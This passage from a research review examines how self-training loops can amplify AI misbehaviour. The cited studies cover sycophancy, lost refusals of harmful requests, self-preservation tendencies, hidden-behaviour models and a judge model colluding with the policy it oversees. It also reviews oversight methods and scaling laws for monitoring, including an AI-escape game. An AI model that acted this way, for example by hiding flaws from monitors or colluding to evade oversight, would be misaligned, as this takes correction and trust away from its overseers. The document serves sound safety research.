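| DPO | The original model | Trait constant or fading | One combination of settings, with no growth after the second cycle |

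Roe and colleagues explain the difference by noting that imitation copies a fixed target imperfectly, whereas continued DPO pushes the model further from the original in the same direction each time. When imitation did amplify the trait, it also tended to ruin the model. The models that fared best wrote little except repeated emojis. Under DPO, the answers stayed mostly coherent while the trait grew, although sentences became very short. A developer would therefore be more likely to release the DPO model without noticing the problem.

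These results are only indirect evidence about judge-and-refine loops. The study used no critic or independent judge, and its preference for the latest model's answers was a fixed rule. A real judge might prefer either the more or the less sycophantic answer. The datasets were small, the questions were single-turn, and each trait had only 12 test questions. Since the imitation runs generally restarted from the original model, the study also provides little evidence about imitation that continues from one model to the next.

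Still, the DPO result is relevant to Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop, which also continued training from the previous model. It adds to the evidence from Wolf and colleagues and from Ye and colleagues that restarting from the original model is safer. Restarting has a drawback, though, if the original model lacks the good conduct that developers want to keep. Fading is reassuring when the trait is misanthropy, but honesty learned in an early round could presumably fade too.

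In these experiments the trait was visible in the training text, so a competent judge could have filtered it out. Cloud and colleagues (2025) described a case where filtering wouldn't work, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain the procedure and re-examine it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A prompt tells a teacher model to love cats, and the teacher then continues lists of random numbers. A program discards any answer that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers. A student model is fine-tuned on the remaining answers without seeing the prompt, and afterwards it sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal.

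Nief and colleagues find the effect fragile. In the models they tested, it depended on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The effect was strongest when the added set was of intermediate size, and it disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. It also depended on the prompt. A Qwen model that normally mentioned wolves in 9 per cent of its answers did so in up to 50 per cent when training and testing used the same standard opening instruction. Without that instruction at test time, the figure never exceeded about 13 per cent.

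This makes subliminal learning a less likely way for a loop to pass on bad conduct by accident, especially if developers train all the weights, but doesn't rule it out. In the 2025 paper, the effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's models, and Nief and colleagues couldn't examine how OpenAI fine-tunes them. A preference for an animal may also spread more or less easily than a tendency to deceive.

### Drift in models that started out safe

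A loop can also produce bad conduct that no earlier model showed. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) trained models repeatedly with methods close to Hübotter and colleagues' self-distillation, but mostly gave the teacher a short cue instead of feedback.

The training used 20 harmful requests, all of which the original models had refused or answered safely. The cues included "Excellent" and "I like Owls", neither of which made the original models more willing to help with harmful requests. After repeated self-distillation, however, the models complied with far more of the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, a standard safety test that didn't include the training requests. In the version where the teacher saw "Excellent" while writing the answers, compliance rose from 31 to 97 per cent for a 14-billion-parameter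 Qwen3 model and from 26 to 94 per cent for Phi-4. The models still performed as well on mathematics and instruction-following, so ordinary capability tests would not have detected the change.

The effect was smaller when the model trained on answers it had written without the cue, but compliance still reached 47 to 73 per cent with these two cues. The effect also appeared when another model played a friendly user who praised the refusals and put no pressure on the model to comply, with Qwen3's compliance rising to as much as 64 per cent. Larger models changed more. Compliance fell slightly in the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) and rose by 64 percentage points in the largest (32 billion).

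Abdel Sadek and colleagues' tentative explanation is that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of the first few words of an answer, and each update adds to the change. Safety training seems to act largely on those first words, so a model that no longer begins with a refusal may go on to help. The cue "Do not help with my request" didn't make the models less safe, which fits this account.

The headline figures come from the stage of training when the models were least safe. If training continued for long enough, the text degenerated. Randomly chosen harmless requests didn't make the models less safe, but harmless requests that the researchers selected to do so raised Qwen3's compliance with harmful requests to as much as 83 per cent. The experiment had no judge to select answers. A judge could have rejected the first answer that complied with a harmful request, but it couldn't have detected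 the earlier shift in probabilities, because the model was still writing refusals.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examined more ordinary self-training by testing models before and after several published methods of self-improvement. One was Absolute Zero, in which a model sets itself programming tasks and tries to solve them. Safety scores fell in every model that had trained on data it generated itself. The decline was gradual in two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, which were tested every ten steps over 200 training steps. Another system learned to operate a computer by practising on tasks matched to its weaknesses. After this training, it no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided phishing sites.

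Running a program shows whether the code works, but not whether the model should have agreed to write it. A loop with an external objective can therefore measure competence reliably while the model's conduct gets worse. However, the decline may have little to do with self-improvement itself. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite earlier research in which fine-tuning on harmless instructions also weakened refusals. Developers could perhaps prevent much of this loss by including safety questions in every round, as long as they had a reliable way to judge the answers.

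Shao, Ren and colleagues also found a large decline in refusals without retraining. A 480-billion-parameter Qwen programming model summarised lessons from its past work and kept them in its prompt for later tasks. Over three rounds, its refusal rate on risky programming requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent. Deleting these notes should restore its original behaviour, but lessons that a loop has trained into the weights can't be removed this way.

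### Flaws that the judge selects for

A consistent judge pulls the policy towards the same standard every round, which should counteract some kinds of drift. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that if a model repeatedly retrains on outputs chosen according to a reward model, the process maximises the expected reward. The proof doesn't require the reward to be a good one, so the process would also maximise whatever a judge favours by mistake.

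A later paper, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), examines loops in which some of the people choosing the data are malicious. The loop can still reach the highest reward despite some malicious choices, but it becomes vulnerable when those choices are negatively correlated with what users want. A judge's unintentional errors could do the same damage if they were also negatively correlated with what users want.

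Even correct verdicts can reinforce a flaw. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a model to write two kinds of answer whenever a request contained the words "can you". About half of these answers were good but mentioned "AI", often for no reason, and the rest were poor and didn't mention it. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 requests, and the researchers paired the best answer with the worst.

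When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79 per cent of the time. But the better answers usually contained the word, so in 41 per cent of the pairs the chosen answer contained "AI" and the rejected one didn't. The reverse happened in only 0.1 per cent. The imbalance was nearly as large when people ranked the answers instead. A reward model trained on GPT-4.1's choices learned to reward the word itself, scoring the answer with it higher in 77 per cent of otherwise similar pairs.

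Reinforcement learning and DPO both raised the share of answers containing "AI" from about 19 per cent to nearly 100. Picking the best of 16 answers with the reward model raised it from 20 to 60 per cent. The same selection also amplified nine other, more worrying tendencies, including sexism, promotion of particular brands and self-preservation. The answers improved in quality, so a developer looking only at win rates would have missed these changes.

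Hahm and colleagues deliberately linked quality to bias, and the amplification disappeared when they removed the link. The experiment therefore establishes the mechanism but not how often it occurs. The link could also arise naturally, for example if a model sounds overconfident mainly when it knows the answer. A preference pair records which answer won but not why, which may be one reason Ye and Benton's judges did better when they learned from written critiques. Repeating the process with new preference data solved the problem only when Hahm and colleagues accepted worse answers.

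If the model is its own judge, a habit can grow just because it is already common. Fu and colleagues analyse a simplified loop in which the reward is the model's own log-probabilities. With one natural setting of the penalty for moving away from the current model, each ideal update squares every answer's probability and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model flatters a user 60 per cent of the time and answers frankly otherwise, the chance of flattery rises to 69 per cent after one round, 84 after two and 96 after three. If the chance starts at 40 per cent, it falls to 4 per cent after three rounds. In this setting, repeated rounds preserve good conduct only if the model already behaves well more than half the time.

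A judge that grades answers on their merits is less circular than this, but *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites earlier research in which training a model on rewards it assigned itself strengthened its preference for its own writing. The survey also cites evidence that political bias can grow over repeated cycles, even when researchers prevent the general loss of quality that often comes with training on generated text.

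*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) tracked both quality and rule-breaking over up to 20 cycles of self-improvement. Qwen3-8B worked on 63 tasks each in programming, mathematics and truthful question-answering, with automatic checks that could stop the process. The evidence is weak because the cycles seem to have revised answers without retraining the model, and the paper gives contradictory figures for how many tasks reached a stable result. The paper reports no violations in programming or mathematics, where the rules covered things like valid syntax. The truthfulness tasks had 170 violations, mostly invented facts and overconfident claims, and their quality scores improved much less.

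## What has been proposed to bring the loop closer to the scheme?

Most proposals bring people back into the loop, with models as assistants. A person might inspect each new model before the next round, grade answers with help from a critic model, or take part in the research used to design the loop. These changes would add to simpler fixes, such as giving the judge fresh expert feedback and restarting each round from the original model. So far, researchers have mostly tested individual parts of the proposals, and the results suggest that help from a model often makes people agree with it more, even when it is wrong.

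### Inspecting the model between rounds

A judge scores answers but doesn't examine the model that wrote them. Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed adding an examination in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. In his version of the scheme, a human assisted by the current model M inspects M whenever there is a change in the system M is learning to imitate. The human looks for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour, using inputs designed to provoke failures and tools that reveal M's internal workings.

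In a judge-and-refine loop, this inspection would follow each training stage, before the new model writes the next drafts or takes over as judge. It might reveal changes that aren't visible in the answers, such as the gradual shift in probabilities that Abdel Sadek and colleagues described in models that still refused harmful requests.

This schedule guarantees that the overseer is at least as strong as any system M has learned to imitate, but the overseer may not be stronger than M, because M may find a more efficient way to do the same work. Hubinger thinks M must find one for the method to compete with ordinary training. Even a stronger overseer could miss deception if hiding it is easier than finding it. The inspections therefore need to catch deception as soon as it appears, before the model starts to conceal it. Training could also stall if the models are too opaque to ever pass inspection.

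A variant trains M directly to reduce the overseer's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. This gives the overseer more influence, but it also rewards M for looking safe. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's safety strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) warn that training against a monitor could lead a model to hide bad behaviour instead of dropping it.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often one model can find a flaw hidden in another. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and used training to remove most of their tendency to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each version at length and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of attempts. This rose to 58.0 per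 cent with the most useful tool, which has another model write many openings for the target to continue.

That tool worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. Judge-and-refine loops train on example answers too, so the tool may also help less with their flaws. Haiku also started with the information that each model had a hidden behaviour, whereas a real inspector would first have to decide whether anything was wrong. But Hubinger's overseer might do better than Haiku, a small model working alone, because it would include a person.

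Developers already run some checks of this kind. Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.1 found a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour. An Anthropic system card from April 2026 covers the model's behaviour during training and an assessment before internal deployment. Developers could run the same checks between rounds of a loop, but this would cost more.

### Helping a person judge

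Google DeepMind uses the term "amplified oversight" for methods that help a person judge answers they couldn't judge alone. Shah and colleagues want the person's feedback to be as good as if they understood all the model's reasons for an answer and could reflect on it for as long as they liked. Meeting this goal would provide the information that Christiano's overseer needs and most model judges lack.

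One example is a legal contract of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers would take a very long time to check all of it, but if a second model points out a few suspicious lines, a lawyer can quickly decide whether those lines are a problem. A loop could do this through debate, with two copies of the policy criticising each other's answers and a person's decision providing the training signal.

Debate works only if refuting a lie is easier than defending one successfully. A dishonest debater might break a claim into many smaller ones, where just one is false and neither side knows which. The honest debater then can't show the judge where the error is. Christiano's scheme could face a similar problem, since it also relies on breaking questions into parts.

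The evidence on debate is mixed. Several studies let debaters read a story that the judge could see only in short quotations. According to Shah and colleagues, two early studies with human debaters did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. A later study found an improvement with strong human debaters, but not with GPT-4 in their place. When the judge could see the same information as the debaters, debate did not significantly outperform asking a weaker model for the answer.

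Amplified oversight also addresses only mistakes in the training signal. A model could receive perfect feedback and still behave badly in a situation it never met in training, so amplified oversight does not resolve Armstrong's objection about the next model's wider tasks and powers.

### Critics for human graders

OpenAI tested a simpler arrangement with one critic and no debate. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, with reinforcement learning.

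Graders preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques were more thorough than contractors working alone. They also reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone, but didn't catch more real ones.

CriticGPT was also useful outside code. It found apparent problems in ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called flawless. When people reviewed those answers alongside the critiques, they lowered the rating substantially in 24 per cent of cases. Without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to only 6 per cent of the answers that the first had called flawless.

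McAleese and colleagues assume that better grading leads to a better policy, but they did not test this because it would have been too expensive. They warn that a critic could introduce consistent biases, which might make training worse.

The most obvious problem is the human time required. The contractors took about 50 minutes to write a typical critique, so 10,000 critiques would take more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person. A loop might need new critiques every round. Hubinger suggests saving time by using the model in place of the human when the model is confident.

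Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had some success with a similar division of work in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They built a model that checks facts with a search engine and tested it on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers.

| Who checked the sentences | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| The model alone | 87.7% |
| The model, with people taking the 280 sentences it was least sure of | 89.3% |
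| The same, with people also shown the model's search results and evidence | 91.3% |

Raters who saw the model's verdict together with its reasoning or its confidence became less accurate on the sentences the model had got wrong. Showing them evidence without a verdict avoided this. But the benefit disappeared once the raters had more practice, and showing them everything then made them less accurate than giving them no help.

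This success has been hard to repeat on other tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, combined people's answers with those of GPT-5-mini on questions from eight sources, but accuracy rose only from 68.9 to 69.3 per cent. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9 per cent of the questions, and the model's confidence poorly predicted which questions those were.

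They also tried splitting up the questions, the part of Christiano's scheme that judge-and-refine loops lack, but with the roles reversed. The model chose the subtasks, people answered the ones it was unsure about, and the model combined the results. On small sets of questions where the model had low confidence, people's accuracy rose by 10 to 25 percentage points in fact-finding, reading comprehension and very difficult exam questions. It didn't rise on three sets that tested whether people could detect deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the subtasks were about the topic of a conversation and not about whether the speaker was being deceptive. This failure is a serious limitation for safety and supports Christiano's view that choosing subquestions needs human judgement.

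The largest and most worrying test, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including unsafe plans and possible deception. Groups of three people were right 62.5 per cent of the time without help, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3 per cent of the time. The groups and the model made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which to trust would have been right 78.0 per cent of the time.

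Other groups saw three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short explanation. Their overall accuracy was almost the same, at 61.7 per cent, but on the questions Sonnet had got wrong it was only 20.6 per cent, compared with 36.7 per cent for people without help. Splitting the questions into subtasks with Gemini's help had much the same effect, although overall accuracy rose to 64.5 per cent.

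Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't prove that the help caused the difference. A human overseer is most valuable for correcting the model judge's mistakes. If the help does remove those corrections, it could make the loop less safe even when average accuracy rises or stays the same. The raters were recruited online, and specialists might be less easily swayed.

### Using the previous model as judge

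Even with help, people can't check every answer in a large training run. Shah and colleagues therefore expect developers to use cheaper model judges for most of the work, and suggest using the previous generation of the model to judge the new one. This is close to Christiano's induction, except that a single copy of the previous model does the judging instead of a human assisted by many copies.

The loop depends on the previous generation being aligned, because a misaligned judge might deliberately let the policy's bad behaviour pass. Developers can test for this by inserting known failures into real answers and seeing whether the judge reports them. To protect a particular behaviour, the judge would have to ignore it almost every time, because reporting even half the cases would probably train it away. The test could still miss a misaligned judge if the judge and the policy both respond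 to a signal that the inserted failures lack. Paraphrasing the policy's answers before the judge reads them would remove some of these signals.

Even without collusion, a judge can also share the policy's faults. In tests by Shi and colleagues, the correlation between errors was 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 for people and a model. A person therefore added more new information than a second model, despite being no more accurate. This is a good reason to pay for some human judgement, provided that people form their opinion before seeing the model's.

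### How large a step is safe?

If each model oversees the next, the capability gap between them affects whether oversight succeeds. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often a chain of overseers would succeed. At each step, a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step.

They began with single contests between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. Their measure of skill was the Elo rating, which comes from chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is E_G and its opponent's is E_H, then:

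```
chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400))
```

They measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They estimated how skill in each game changes with general ability, then calculated the chance that every step in a chain would succeed. The table gives the results for a total gap of 400 points in general ability, at which people would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91 per cent of the time.

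| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As a group of five villagers, find the one secret enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is barely above 50%. All four figures assume the best possible number of steps, so smaller steps don't solve the problem by themselves. Smaller steps make each contest easier, but they also add contests, and the overseer has to win them all.

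The made-up example below applies the formula to a total gap of 800 points, assuming that skill in the game rises point for point with general ability. In the third column, overseeing is easier than evading oversight, so an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal ability. In the last column, the overseer has no such advantage.

| Steps | Gap in ability at each step | Success with a 400-point advantage | Success with no advantage |
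|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 400 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 200 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 100 | 27% | 0.03% |

With the advantage, four steps are better than one, but eight are worse than four. Each extra step reduces the chance of success without it. Engels and colleagues prove that when a game of this kind strongly favours the overseer, the best number of steps approaches the total gap multiplied by ln(10)/400. Each step is then about 174 points, a gap at which the stronger player would normally win 73 per cent of the time.

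In three of the four real games, Mafia, Debate and Wargames, greater ability helped the overseer more than its opponent, so longer chains worked better as the total gap grew. In the fourth, Backdoor Code, it helped the opponent more, and two steps were best for some gaps but only one for the largest. So there is no single safe step size between rounds. To choose one, a developer would need to know how quickly the policy gets better at misleading the overseer and how quickly the overseer gets better at noticing.

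These percentages aren't forecasts for an ordinary training round. The researchers instructed the opponents to defeat oversight, whereas most policies in a loop have no such instruction. The games were simple, and the researchers calculated the results for chains from single contests rather than running any. They treated the steps as independent, but if each overseer inherits its predecessor's blind spots, failures at different steps could have the same cause. But Christiano's overseer would include a person and many copies of the model, which might provide the advantage that the third column assumes, though these experiments didn't test that.

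### Keeping people in the research

Jason Weston, who co-wrote the paper on self-rewarding models, now argues against taking people out of AI research. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) proposes co-improvement, in which developers train models specifically to do research with people. People and models would work together to choose problems, build tests, design and run experiments, analyse failures, and write the principles a model should follow.

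People could oversee a judge-and-refine loop by revising the judge's rubric between rounds, without necessarily grading individual answers. For example, they might notice that the judge had begun to reward overconfidence, and work out why with a model's help before changing the rubric. Bai and colleagues did something similar when they rewrote principles that had made their assistant preachy. Revising the rubric this way would let people direct amplification again, but over whole rounds instead of single questions.

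Weston and Foerster expect co-improvement to be faster than full automation, as well as safer, because people and models are currently good at different things. Their position paper has no experiments, and the tests of assisted raters are a reason for caution, because combining people and models usually gained little even though their strengths differed. Joint research allows much more discussion than a rating task, so it might go better.

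The advantage in speed may also be temporary. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) is concerned about AI systems that design their own successors. If that process accelerates, people may be unable to keep up with its speed or the complexity of the decisions, even if the AI tries to help them. They could still formally approve each step, but only because the AI argued that it was safe. Conitzer compares this to a judge deciding on bail after a program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, researchers would find it much harder to reject a superhuman model's case for its own successor.
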